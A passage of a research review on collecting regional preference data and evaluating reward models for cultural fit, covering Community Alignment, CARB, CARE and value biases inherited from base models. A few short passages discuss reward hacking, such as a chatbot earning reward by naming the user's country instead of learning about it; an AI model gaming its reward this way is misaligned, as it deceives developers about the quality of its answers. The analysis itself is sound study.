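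Zhang and colleagues generated sets of four answers to their survey prompts and counted the sets with at least one answer expressing a given value. Averaged across models, only 15% of sets contained a traditional answer and 30% a survival answer. If every answer had the same independent chance of being traditional, that chance would be about 4%, and a developer would need 23 answers per prompt for 60% of sets to contain a traditional one. Some prompts are more likely than others to produce traditional answers, so the number needed would probably be higher.

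Zhang and colleagues used negatively correlated sampling, which generates candidate responses together so that one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They told a single model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values." Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60% and of survival values from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither. For the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", ordinary sampling from GPT-4o gave four versions of "Of course! What's on your mind?" The new instruction produced one answer that defended slowing down and another that suggested working for five minutes.

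Four in ten sets still had no traditional answer, and the traditional answers in the rest were written by a language model. If those answers are caricatures, traditional-minded annotators may reject them for reasons unrelated to their own values. Adding candidates can also change which answer a pooled reward model ranks highest, as the Borda count example showed, so developers can't assume that the choice of sampling method is neutral.

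### Training on the two kinds of candidates

To test whether wider coverage helps training, Zhang and colleagues built three datasets from PRISM's opening prompts, using 5,463 for training and 608 for testing. The first had four independent answers to each prompt from Llama-3.3-70B. The second kept PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models. In the third, Llama-3.3-70B wrote the answers using negatively correlated sampling. In place of human annotators, a GPT-4o judge picked the answer in each set that best expressed one chosen value, such as traditional values.

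They trained two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, by four methods. These were showing the model ten examples of preferred answers in its instructions, fine-tuning on the preferred answers, DPO, and group relative policy optimization, a form of reinforcement learning. Afterwards the same judge compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. A win rate of 50% means that training did not move the model towards the chosen value. The results for DPO were:

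| Value trained for | One model, independent answers (8B / 70B) | 21 models, independent answers (8B / 70B) | One model, negatively correlated answers (8B / 70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% / 51% | 53% / 52% | 70% / 64% |
| Traditional | 49% / 50% | 56% / 53% | 81% / 82% |
| Self-expression | 68% / 59% | 63% / 62% | 96% / 87% |
| Survival | 51% / 58% | 62% / 60% | 81% / 85% |

Using 21 models instead of one helped a little with traditional and survival values. Changing the instruction to a single model helped far more, even for the values that models already favour, presumably because a model learns little from a preferred answer when the rejected ones resemble it. The other two training methods showed the same pattern, with win rates from 55% to 88% on the new candidates. Adding examples to the instructions worked less reliably. For survival values, the smaller model reached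 only 43% with them, below the 49% it reached with PRISM's original answers, contrary to the paper's claim of improvement in every case.

The experiment shows that standard methods learned little from ordinary candidates, even with a perfectly consistent annotator. It doesn't show that traditional-minded people would like the trained models, because the same AI judge labelled the data and marked the results. Zhang and colleagues regard the failure of standard methods as the stronger result and concede that their evidence for the remedy covers only these two value dimensions.

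The experiments did not produce a standalone reward model either, because the judge supplied the reward in reinforcement learning. During that training, when the penalty for drifting from the starting model was too weak, some models trained on PRISM's original answers replied "no" to almost everything. One DPO run produced strings of counting numbers until the team strengthened the equivalent setting.

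### The Community Alignment dataset

The team then used negatively correlated sampling to collect human judgements. Zhang and colleagues reported almost 200,000 comparisons in the 2025 version, and a second round that autumn brought the total to 233,319. Each comparison is a choice among four answers, so it yields three preference pairs, or about 700,000 in all. On the first turn of a conversation, three answers come from negatively correlated sampling and the fourth is an ordinary Llama answer. On later turns, all four come from negatively correlated sampling.

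The 3,603 annotators live in the same five countries as the YouGov survey respondents but are different people. A data-labelling company hired them at $28 to $90 an hour and told them to follow their own opinion instead of a rubric. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi. Annotators outside India were native speakers of the language they read, as were the annotators for CARE, a multilingual preference dataset. For 44% of the comparisons, annotators also explained their choice in writing.

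| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per annotator | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

The shared prompts are probably the most useful feature for studying regions. When only one person judges each prompt, differences between annotators are mixed up with differences in what they asked. With at least ten judgements per prompt, researchers can see whether people disagree about the same answers. A national estimate still has to combine many prompts, because a sample of ten has a standard error of 16 percentage points when a country is evenly split between two answers.

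The annotators are less representative than the survey respondents. Zhang and colleagues tried to match each country's chatbot users on age, gender, ethnicity and education, but report that they fell short. People over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. All annotators had to know some English, because the instructions were in English and staff checked the written explanations in English. In India, 69% of annotators were men, 74% were under 35 and about 82% had completed a post-secondary qualification.

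The second round of collection targeted the missing groups, and the team also selected a subset of 2,215 annotators who roughly match their countries on age, gender and ethnicity. They could not balance education and warn against treating even this subset as fully representative. An Indian reward model trained on all the Indian data would mostly reflect the preferences of young, educated men who know English.

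### What a national reward model can predict

If people within a country disagree a lot and countries differ only a little, a national reward model has limited room to improve on a global one. Suppose two countries have equal populations, and 60% of people in one and 40% in the other prefer answer $x$. Across both countries, the variance of the choice is 0.25. The difference between the countries accounts for 0.01 of that, or 4%, and disagreement within each country accounts for the rest. A reward model that always predicts the local majority's choice will be right about 60% of individual choices, which is the most any model can achieve without knowing more about the person.

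In the earlier example, where 80% of one region and 20% of the other preferred $x$, knowing the region would explain 36% of the variance and allow 80% accuracy. The survey suggests that everyday prompts are closer to the 60–40 case, or show even less difference between regions. In a test of regional fit, a score of 60% against individual annotators' choices may therefore mean that the model is poor, or that the model is good but people within the country disagree. Testing against each prompt's majority choice avoids this ambiguity but needs several annotators per prompt.

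Value surveys seem to give a different result. Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple classifier on answers to the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart. From one person's answers, the classifier identified whether they lived in India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia or Zimbabwe with 89.4% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Only two of these countries are also in Community Alignment, and the survey questions were directly about values.

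The classifier also combined many answers. If 60% of people in one country and 40% in another choose a given answer to each of 41 unrelated questions, the majority of a person's answers will point to the right country about 90% of the time, compared with 60% for a single answer. So a country can have a recognisable set of values even though its people disagree about nearly every question. A reward model scores responses to one prompt at a time, where differences between countries are hardest to detect.

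Agarwal and colleagues also used DPO to train a small Llama model on Community Alignment data and compared its answers with national profiles from GLOBE, a separate survey of managers' values. Training moved the model's answers moderately closer to India's profile but not to Brazil's, even though the Brazilian training set was larger. This is consistent with everyday preferences carrying a weak national signal, but managers' views of hierarchy and ambition may instead be a poor benchmark for preferences about travel advice.

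National averages can also hide that a model serves some people badly. In one experiment, Kirk and colleagues let random groups of 100 Americans choose a language model for everyone by average rating. Compared with representative groups, all-white groups chose models that did slightly better with the population as a whole but worse with non-white participants. A national reward model that optimises an average could likewise do better overall but worse for a minority, without its builders noticing. Agarwal and colleagues raise a related worry that a chatbot will stereotype users if it always gives their country's typical answer, but will flatten the differences between them if it ignores nationality.

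A national reward model still makes sense for prompts on which most of a country agrees. The methods that learn from an individual's own choices seem more promising where the country is divided, and Community Alignment has enough comparisons per annotator to test them.

### From surveys to real use

The YouGov respondents judged answers to prompts written by other people, and Zhang and colleagues note that people might apply different criteria to their own questions. Someone with a real deadline probably cares more about whether advice on procrastination works than about the values behind it. Annotators wrote many of the prompts in PRISM and Community Alignment, but both projects encouraged them to discuss topics related to their values, so disagreement may be more common in these datasets than in ordinary use.

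PRISM also gives reason to doubt that people can predict what they will prefer. Before the conversations, participants rated how important it was for a chatbot to be factual, creative, safe and so on. After each conversation, they rated how much the same qualities had mattered in choosing their favourite answer. The two sets of ratings correlated only weakly, although Kirk and colleagues say that the topics, the models or the design of the task may partly explain this.

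This is a difficulty for projects that build preference data from value surveys. PLURAL, a dataset by Agarwal and colleagues, contains about 500,000 synthetic preference pairs for 20 countries. Language models wrote the pairs from the survey answers of 2,000 people and labelled as "preferred" whichever reply agreed with a person's stated values. PLURAL covers countries where PRISM has a handful of participants and Community Alignment has none, and its respondents are far closer to a national cross-section. But the respondents never saw the replies, so the labels are still based on what people believe, not on which answers they would rather receive.

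Even a choice made in a live conversation shows only what someone liked on first reading. Kirk and colleagues warn that people may prefer answers that are bad for them, for example because they lack information that would change their minds. To find out whether a regional reward model serves people in that region better, researchers would need to follow users over time and see whether they act on the advice and are glad they did.

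## How existing reward models score culturally specific answers

National preference data is expensive to collect, so it matters how well existing reward models judge culturally specific answers. The broadest test is CARB, the Cultural Awareness Reward Modeling Benchmark, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (not the team behind Community Alignment). It has 8,576 prompts covering ten cultures, each represented by one language. Each prompt has one correct answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing would score 25%.

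### How CARB defines a correct answer

| Domain | Prompts | Source of the prompts | What makes an answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge | 2,080 | Collections of facts about customs and etiquette | It agrees with the source |
| Values | 2,496 | World Values Survey | It matches the country's survey result |
| Safety | 2,000 | Collections of offensive text | It responds without joining in |
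| Language | 2,000 | Idioms and proverbs | It conveys the idiom as a native speaker would |

For everyday knowledge, the team had GPT-4o turn statements from English-language sources into questions and translate them. A strong language model then wrote the correct answer from the matching source text, and three models drawn at random wrote wrong answers from a mismatched text. For a question about China, the mismatched text might be an American or Mexican one on the same topic. The team then used software to compare each answer with the matching text, regenerating correct answers that differed too much from it and discarding wrong answers that were too similar.

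One question asks which statements about Chinese etiquette are true. The correct answer is that tipping is demeaning, because it is something a superior does to an inferior. Two of the wrong answers describe tipping as a mark of respect for good service. Both would be true in some other countries, and both are fluent, so a reward model can't reject them for bad writing.

The values questions use role-play. One asks how a Japanese person would respond, on a scale from 1 to 10, to the statement that science and technology make life healthier, easier and more comfortable. The answer key gives a single figure, 8, for the 1,353 Japanese people surveyed. The correct answer expresses agreement at about that level, and the three wrong ones are complaints that people have lost touch with nature or with each other. A Japanese person who distrusts technology could have written any of the three. This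 domain therefore tests a reward model's factual knowledge of Japanese values, not its ability to predict which replies Japanese users like.

The human checks have a similar limit. Three annotators reviewed 200 prompts per culture, using the source texts and machine back-translations. The paper's main text reports agreement above 80%, but an appendix gives 81% on whether the wrong answers were factually wrong and only 72% on whether the correct answers were culturally appropriate. The same three people appear to have covered all ten cultures, in which case they can't have judged most of the answers as locals. CARB measures agreement with reference texts and survey results, and because some of its answers are disputed, it is unclear how high a perfect reward model would score.

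Qwen3-235B, the large open chatbot from Alibaba that ranked first, also wrote some of the answers, including at least one correct one. This may have given it an advantage if models favour text like their own. Zhang, Chen and colleagues did guard against the common bias towards long answers by keeping correct and wrong answers similar in length.

### Scores by model, language and domain

Among the models tested in 2025, Qwen3-235B scored 76.5% and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 75.9%. The best scalar reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, came fifth with 73.0%. Much stronger chatbots have appeared since then.

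The scores by language are a poor guide to how well reward models handle each culture. Averaged over the ten leading models, German comes first at 80.5%, while English (71.6%), Spanish (70.9%) and Arabic (67.5%) come last, below Thai and Vietnamese. Zhang, Chen and colleagues attribute differences between languages to the amount of training text available, and languages with more text did score higher across their top 50 models. But that can't explain English's low position. A likelier reason is that English, Spanish and Arabic each have 384 questions about values, twice as many as each of the other seven languages, and values were the hardest domain.

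Zhang, Chen and colleagues attribute the low scores on values to the subjectivity of the topic. The way the questions are written probably contributes too. A wrong answer about tipping contradicts a documented custom, while a wrong answer about technology is an opinion that some people in the country hold. To reject that opinion, a reward model must have learned what the national average is, and ordinary preference training does little to encourage this.

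Safety was the easiest domain, with most leading models scoring around 80%. In the Spanish example, a user swears about the arrest of a hacker, and the correct answer tells them off for swearing. Any reward model with general safety training is likely to favour that reply, which has little to do with Spain. A high overall score on CARB may therefore partly reflect skills that are not cultural.

In English, scalar models did better than generative ones on the language questions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt about politely declining a colleague's invitation to an after-work gathering. The correct answer ends "I'd love to join another time", and a wrong one ends "maybe I can join next time". They argue that training on pairs makes scalar models more sensitive to such details. It would be hard to find a cultural norm that separates the two replies, though, so the scalar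 models may have matched an arbitrary choice in the answer key.

The benchmark also uses one language per culture, so its scores can't separate countries that share a language. "Spanish" combines Spain and Mexico, and "Arabic" combines Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Jordan. The benchmark has no country in Africa or South America. Zhang, Chen and colleagues reply that their languages correspond to the major cultural groupings in large international surveys. This is a reasonable defence of the labels, but it doesn't resolve the lack of country-level scores.

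### Whether CARB scores predict the results of training

A benchmark is useful to developers if reward models that score well on it also train better chatbots. To test this for CARB, Zhang, Chen and colleagues used 17 reward models to train copies of the same small Llama model on 15,000 prompts in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. GPT-4o then rated the trained models' answers on BLEnD, a test of everyday knowledge in different cultures, and OMGEval, a set of open-ended questions in several languages. The reward models' CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in these ratings, while their scores on M-RewardBench, the translated version of RewardBench, explained less than 10%.

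The sharp contrast between CARB and M-RewardBench depends largely on one entry in the list of 17. The list includes a scalar model called ArmoRM twice, with different results. The second entry scores 66% on CARB but only 31% on M-RewardBench, well below the 50% expected from guessing on pairs. Without that entry, CARB's $r^2$ is almost unchanged, at about 0.66, but M-RewardBench's rises from 0.02 to 0.35 on BLEnD and from 0.04 to 0.23 on OMGEval. The published scores therefore don't establish that a developer who chooses a reward model by its score on a translated general benchmark learns almost nothing about its effect on cultural answers.

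In a second test, 20 reward models chose among answers from four language models using best-of-N. The average rank correlation between the reward models' benchmark scores and their results on cultural tests was 0.66 for CARB and 0.27 for M-RewardBench. But the two published tables rank the same reward models differently on the same cultural tests. The rankings should match, because the test results don't depend on which benchmark they are compared with. For one combination of language model and test, a reward model is third in one table and last in the other. Using the rankings from CARB's table for both benchmarks would raise M-RewardBench's average correlation to about 0.49.

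CARB still predicts cultural results better in both recalculations, which supports using a culture-specific benchmark, but general ability seems to matter more than the original figures suggest. The tests mainly cover cultural knowledge, so they provide little evidence that a high CARB score predicts good judgement on tone or contested values.

### Cultural content and surface cues

A reward model could choose the right answer for the wrong reason, for instance because it mentions the right country. Zhang, Chen and colleagues took 100 knowledge questions for each of Arabic, Chinese and Spanish and edited the correct answers in four ways. One of these answers describes the Chinese as valuing collectivism and family ties. The edits were as follows:

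- reversing the content, so that the Chinese value individualism and personal space
- removing the cultural label, so that "the Chinese" becomes "people"
- translating the answer into another language
- rephrasing it without changing the meaning

Only the reversal makes the answer wrong, so it should change the score most. It did for the best of the five scalar reward models and the best two of the five generative ones. The other seven models' scores changed more after the superficial edits. The strongest models in the test didn't show the reliance on surface features that the paper's abstract describes as a general failing.

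A chatbot trained with one of the weaker reward models could earn reward by naming the user's country in every answer instead of learning anything about it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues propose Think-as-Locals, which trains a generative model to write out cultural criteria before it judges an answer.

The test counts some sensible reactions as faults. Zhang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that removing the label makes an answer vaguer, and that reward models normally learn from answers in the same language as the prompt. They reply that a user may ask in one language and need the answer in another. Some do, but a reply in Spanish is a bad answer for most people who ask a question in Chinese. Rephrasing, the cleanest comparison, had the smallest effect. The results are better evidence that weaker models overlook cultural content than that irrelevant cues mislead them.

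The measurements for generative models are also indirect, because they use the probability that a model would itself produce each answer instead of the model's verdicts. This probability had a rank correlation of 0.53 to 0.69 with the model's actual verdicts on CARB.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also report an early example of what they call cultural reward hacking, in which a language model learns to exploit flaws in the reward. They trained a small Llama model with Qwen2.5-7B, one of the seven weaker reward models, as the judge. Rewards on both the training prompts and the test questions peaked after about 100 steps and then fell. This looks more like unstable training than reward hacking, in which the training reward would be expected to keep rising while the real quality of the answers fell.

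### Whose opinions the scores resemble

CARB tests whether a reward model finds a designated correct answer. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) uses survey questions to test whose views reward models favour when no answer is correct. It covers seven open reward models from about 2023. Most of the results come from OpinionQA, which contains 493 questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans, with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

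The reward model scores every answer option $c$ to a question $q$, and a formula turns the scores into percentages:

$$P(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}$$

Elle compares this distribution with the share of each group that chose each option. The alignment of two distributions $D_1$ and $D_2$ over a set of questions $Q$ is

$$A = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{d\big(D_1(q),D_2(q)\big)}{d_{\max}}\right)$$

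where $d$ is a distance between the distributions and $d_{\max}$ is its largest possible value. A perfect match scores 1.

Alignment depended more on the reward model than on the group. When Elle applied the method to PRISM, alignment with the participants as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across reward models. But the models tended to rank the groups similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on OpinionQA. They aligned best with people from the American South and people with less formal education. Their rankings agreed most for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), much less for ethnicity (0.30), and hardly at all for US citizenship (0.05), the closest of these categories to nationality.

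Part of this pattern may come from the method. If a reward model gives three options scores of 1, 0 and −1, the formula converts them to about 67%, 24% and 9%. If another model ranks the options the same way but on a scale five times as wide, its scores are 5, 0 and −5, which become 99.3%, 0.7% and almost nothing. The first model will look closer to any group whose members disagree, although both models would choose the same answer every time. The range from 0.73 to 0.93 could therefore reflect how widely the models spread their scores as well as which answers they favor. Models with narrow spreads would also tend to match divided groups better than united ones, which may be why groups with more extreme political views ranked low.

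Elle argues that the order of the groups matters more than the absolute figures, because training depends on relative preferences. The consistent order is a good reason to check new reward models for shared biases, but it is weak evidence of how well the models fit different regions, since nearly all the detailed results concern groups within one country.

### Whether survey-style measures are stable

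Opinion surveys assume that respondents have opinions and will give roughly the same answer when a question is reworded. Language models often don't behave this way. Elle cites earlier findings that they refuse questions, give invalid answers and react to small changes in prompt format. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) go further in *Randomness, Not Representation*, arguing that evaluations of cultural alignment in language models are unreliable. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, cite that paper as part of a continuing disagreement over whether language models' preferences are stable.

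Scalar reward models avoid some of these difficulties. They can't refuse, and they score each option separately, so the order of the options makes no difference. The wording of the question can still affect the scores, so a claim about a reward model's values is more convincing if it holds across many wordings, and especially if the result reverses when the question is reversed.

Christian and colleagues had ten leading open reward models score one-word answers to questions about the greatest and worst things ever, using 27 wordings of each question. Four of the models were built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3. The answers came from a dictionary that psychologists use to separate agency (freedom, success, ability) from communion (love, family, friendship).

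Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher as answers to "the greatest thing" than Gemma-based ones did, while Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed for "the worst thing", as expected if the scores reflect values. The averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43), a medium-sized difference with a lot of overlap.

A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less dependable results. The two model families differed on authority, loyalty and sanctity words, but the differences had the same direction whether the question was about the greatest thing or the worst thing. Llama-based models, for example, ranked authority words higher than the other family did in both cases. This seems to reflect a bias toward certain words more than a moral position, and asking only about the greatest thing would not have revealed it.

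### Values inherited from the base model

Reward models from different families score answers differently even when they are trained on the same preference data. Earlier work by some of the same researchers compared two reward models that one developer had trained on identical data, one from Gemma and one from Llama. When scoring answers to what the greatest thing is, the Gemma version gave its top scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom".

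Christian and colleagues traced the difference back to the language models on which the reward models were built. The agency and communion gap was already present in the word probabilities of Gemma and Llama before any reward training, and even before the developers had tuned them to follow instructions. They also treated the difference between two language models $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ as if it were a reward:

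$$r_{1 \to 2}(x,y) = c(x) + \beta \log\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)}$$

This is the log-ratio from DPO, plus a term $c(x)$ that is the same for every answer to a prompt. To give little weight to words that neither model would use, they multiplied the difference in log-probabilities by the average of the two probabilities. When they compared a small Gemma with a small Llama this way, "Freedom" scored highest of more than 85,000 words and word fragments, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models, and the gap generally widened with model size.

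The researchers then trained their own scalar reward models from the two small language models, using the same data and settings for each. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two reward models narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then stopped narrowing. Across training sets of different sizes, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and its gap with the other two remained after 100,000 pairs.

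Two reward models from another team still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. That team used a training method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and Christian and colleagues think it may also preserve the base model's biases.

The experiments scored one-word answers, which are very different from the advice a chatbot might give a bereaved user. Christian and colleagues note that their earlier work found similar patterns in longer responses, up to nine word fragments. This is some reassurance, but those responses are still very short, and the researchers did not compare ratings of full replies. The experiments also cover only two value dimensions and reward models of 2 to 3 billion parameters.

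If the finding extends to full answers, many national datasets would leave a regional reward model with values largely from its base model. PRISM provides at most a few thousand pairs for a typical country. Community Alignment averages about 140,000 per country, but each choice yields three pairs, so the pairs are far from independent.

However, 100,000 pairs is not necessarily the minimum for regional data. Christian and colleagues trained on general preference data, in which most pairs probably have nothing to do with freedom or love. Training on such pairs is unlikely to do much to change the scores for those values that the reward model inherited from its base model. A much smaller set of pairs chosen to differ on the relevant value could correct a bias, though the study didn't test this.

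Given this result, researchers should compare regional reward models built on the same base model, and preferably repeat the comparison on a second base. If a Brazilian reward model built on Gemma rewards family ties more than an American one built on Llama, the base models could account for the whole difference. A developer could also measure several base models before collecting local data and start from the one closest to the region's judgements. The country a base model comes from wouldn't be enough to choose one, since Gemma and Llama both come from American companies.

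## Experiments with preference data from native speakers

*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) tested how much training on native speakers' judgements improves chatbots' answers about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. The dataset, also called CARE, contains 3,490 questions and about 31,700 answers, which native speakers rated from 1 to 10. The team used the ratings to tune small chatbots directly, mainly with DPO. They did not train a separate reward model, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well one would judge answers.

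### Collecting the questions

Most of the questions come from existing collections. The largest is Aya, a multilingual set of questions and answers written by native speakers. Guo and colleagues removed by hand the questions with no cultural content, such as how many hearts an octopus has. They kept 1,324 of 4,909 Chinese questions and 600 of 3,264 Japanese ones, but only 457 of 14,210 Arabic ones, so they added 162 from another Arabic collection. They also took 50 to 61 questions per culture from four English-language collections of cultural facts, translated them by hand, and turned them into open questions.

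These sources had plenty of material on culture-specific things (which CARE calls entities) and on proverbs and slang, but very little on social norms or everyday knowledge, which people seldom write down because everyone around them already knows it. Aya and the second Arabic collection together had 40 questions on those two subjects for all three cultures. The team asked native speakers who had lived abroad to write roughly 650 new questions, most of them on norms and everyday life. The writers searched social media for posts about culture shock to get ideas. One question in CARE asks whether the time on a Chinese cinema ticket is when the film starts or when the trailers do.

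More than a third of the questions (1,245) are about other cultures, such as those of the United States and Germany. Among the questions written in Chinese, just over half are.

### From ratings to preference pairs

Nine language models, from large ones such as GPT-4o to small ones such as Mistral-7B, answered every question. Annotators ranked the nine answers by cultural appropriateness and rated each one. The highest-rated and lowest-rated answers to each question formed a preference pair.

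This gives clear-cut pairs, but it also ties the label to model size. On the Chinese test questions, GPT-4o averaged 8.73 and Mistral-7B 3.53, so the preferred answer probably came from a large model most of the time and the rejected one from a small model. Training on such pairs may teach a small chatbot to answer more like a large one in general, as well as to fit Chinese expectations. A useful control would be to ignore the human ratings and label the larger model's answer as preferred on every CARE question. If training on those labels worked equally well, the ratings would be adding little. The published comparisons don't include this control.

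Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators did the main rating. Nine other people (four Chinese, one Arab and four Japanese) each rated the answers to 75 questions as a check. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.84 for Chinese, 0.86 for Arab and 0.92 for Japanese culture. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

These figures are very high for preference data. The wide range of quality among the nine answers must have helped, since it is easy to agree that a correct answer is better than a confused one. Guo and colleagues also excluded controversial topics, such as whether security concerns over the niqab are exaggerated. They kept a question about whether Chinese people like stinky tofu, which can be answered well by saying that some do and many don't.

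A few careful annotators may be enough for questions on which nearly everyone in a country would agree, such as whether to call an older person in China by their first name. But two people can't show what share of Arabs would want a religious reply to a bereaved user, or whether Moroccans and Iraqis would differ. The Chinese and Arab annotators were university students abroad, and the Japanese annotators were graduates who had lived overseas, so their agreement is weak evidence that their compatriots at home would agree with them.

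Native speakers don't always know the answer. Guo and colleagues asked them which test questions they could answer without looking anything up. They said they could answer 87% to 100% of the questions on norms and everyday knowledge, but only 17% of those on Japanese entities and 20% of those on Arabic proverbs and language. For the last two kinds of question, an annotator has to consult a reference, and a well-informed outsider with the same reference might rate the answers just as well.

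### Results by model

Guo and colleagues kept back 150 questions per culture for testing. GPT-4o compared each answer with a human-written reference and scored it out of 10. These scores had a correlation of 0.93 with native speakers' ratings. The average scores before and after DPO were:

| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
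| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

All twelve averages rose, which is stronger evidence than any single gain. If the change on individual questions had a standard deviation of 2 points, an average over 150 questions would have a standard error of 0.16 points, so several of the smaller gains could be due to chance.

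Guo and colleagues conclude that preference training strengthens models that already know a culture but hardly improves weak ones. Mistral's results fit this conclusion, but Llama's do not. Llama started almost as low as Mistral in Chinese but gained 1.10 points, the largest gain in the table, which the paper reports as its headline improvement of "up to 29%". Llama also gained the most in Arabic and Japanese.

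Lack of knowledge may not be Mistral's only problem. When Guo and colleagues asked the untuned Mistral to reason step by step, its Chinese score rose from 3.53 to 4.37, about ten times the gain from DPO. Their conclusion has better support from Swallow, a family of models that other developers made by training Llama, Gemma and Mistral further on Japanese text. The extra training raised Japanese scores by 1.1 to 3.1 points, far more than the 0.1 to 0.4 that CARE then added. Mistral gained 0.40 from CARE after the Japanese training, compared with 0.01 without it. But Llama and Gemma gained less from CARE after the Japanese training, so the conclusion doesn't hold for every model.

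Prompting can also work as well as training. An instruction to answer as a native Chinese person familiar with the culture raised Qwen's Chinese score to 7.94, above the 7.61 it reached with DPO. The equivalent instruction lowered Gemma's Arabic score from 5.33 to 4.07, so developers can't rely on such prompts. Training on CARE still helped in nine of the twelve combinations of model and language when the prompt included the instruction.

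### More data, outside tests and foreign cultures

To see how many pairs are necessary, Guo and colleagues trained six Qwen and Gemma models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on different fractions of the Chinese data. Scores rose with more data, and in one case a quarter of the pairs, or roughly 380, raised the score by 74%. That must have been a small model with a low starting score, because a score above 5.75 can't rise by 74% on a ten-point scale. This is another sign that weak models can benefit.

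The test questions resemble the training questions, and GPT-4o wrote some of the training answers and also judged the results. Tests from other teams are a useful check on both problems. Guo and colleagues used short-answer questions from BLEnD and multiple-choice questions from INCLUDE, a benchmark of regional knowledge in 44 languages. Accuracy did not rise on INCLUDE's Arabic questions, but it rose for most models and cultures, which suggests that the models learned more than the style of CARE's preferred answers. Their scores on general benchmarks barely changed.

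Guo and colleagues also used the foreign questions in CARE to test different mixes of training data. They trained Llama3.1-8B on 675 Chinese-language pairs about China, about other countries, or half and half, and did the same with 547 Arabic pairs. The mixture gave the best results on local culture, but how much it helped is hard to tell because the paper gives two explanations for the same figures. The introduction attributes a rise from 4.69 to 4.87 in Chinese, and from 2.98 to 3.50 in Arabic, to mixing. The results section attributes it to adding native pairs to foreign ones.

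If 4.69 is the score after training on foreign pairs alone, most of Llama's rise from 3.78 came from questions unrelated to China, which would mean that training on the pairs mainly improves answers in general. If 4.69 is the score after training on native pairs alone, mixing the two kinds added 0.18 points, little more than one standard error on the assumption above. The Arabic result is even harder to interpret because CARE contains only 165 Arabic-language questions about other cultures, too few to supply 547 foreign pairs at one pair per question.

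### Native and translated pairs

Translating existing English pairs is much cheaper than collecting new ones. CARE's Chinese and Arab annotators earned $18 an hour, though Guo and colleagues don't give a total cost. They compared CARE with two machine-translated sets, UltraFeedback and OpenOrca, neither of which has human labels. GPT-4 ranked the answers in UltraFeedback, and in OpenOrca, GPT-4's answer is assumed to be better than Llama's. A third set, HelpSteer3, has original Chinese and Japanese conversations with human labels but covers general topics.

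CARE outperformed every available alternative in ten of the twelve combinations of model and language, and trailed by less than 0.1 points in the other two. Guo and colleagues add that it did so with 3 to 17 times fewer pairs. That is true of the translated sets in Arabic and Japanese, but the Chinese translated sets have 1,700 to 2,000 pairs, compared with 1,513 training questions in CARE, and HelpSteer3 is smaller than CARE in both languages it covers.

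Translated UltraFeedback data raised Gemma's Arabic score from 5.33 to 5.77, nearly as high as the 5.85 it reached with CARE. But in Chinese, each of the three general sets lowered Gemma's score slightly.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of translation, because CARE also differs from the translated sets in its subject and in who labelled it. HelpSteer3 is a partial check, since it is native and human-labelled but not about culture. In Chinese, three of the four models did worse with it than with translated UltraFeedback, so the subject of the questions seems to matter more than whether the pairs were originally in Chinese. The judge's ratings had a 0.93 correlation with human ratings, which suggests that a capable model given a good reference answer rates much as a native speaker does. The questions and reference answers that native speakers contributed to CARE may therefore be harder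 to replace than their ratings. A researcher could test this by keeping CARE's questions and replacing only the human ratings.

Objections to translation usually concern content more than grammar. *Pak3H* (2026), an Urdu alignment benchmark, argues that machine-translated datasets carry English assumptions into the new language and lack checks by native speakers. For *Pak3H*, native annotators sorted the questions, adapted their content by hand and corrected the wording with a dictionary. Original pairs are scarce even in widely spoken languages. *IndoPref* (2025), which provides preference pairs in Indonesian, describes preference tuning for that language as underexplored.

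*CAPO* (2025) instead builds preference pairs from machine translations that people have corrected, treating the corrected version as preferred and the raw output as rejected. This requires no new annotation, and *CAPO* uses 100 pairs for each of eight language directions. But the pairs measure accuracy and fluency in languages such as Arabic or Vietnamese, and don't measure which advice people in Egypt or Vietnam would rather receive.

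### A preference set for avoiding cultural harm

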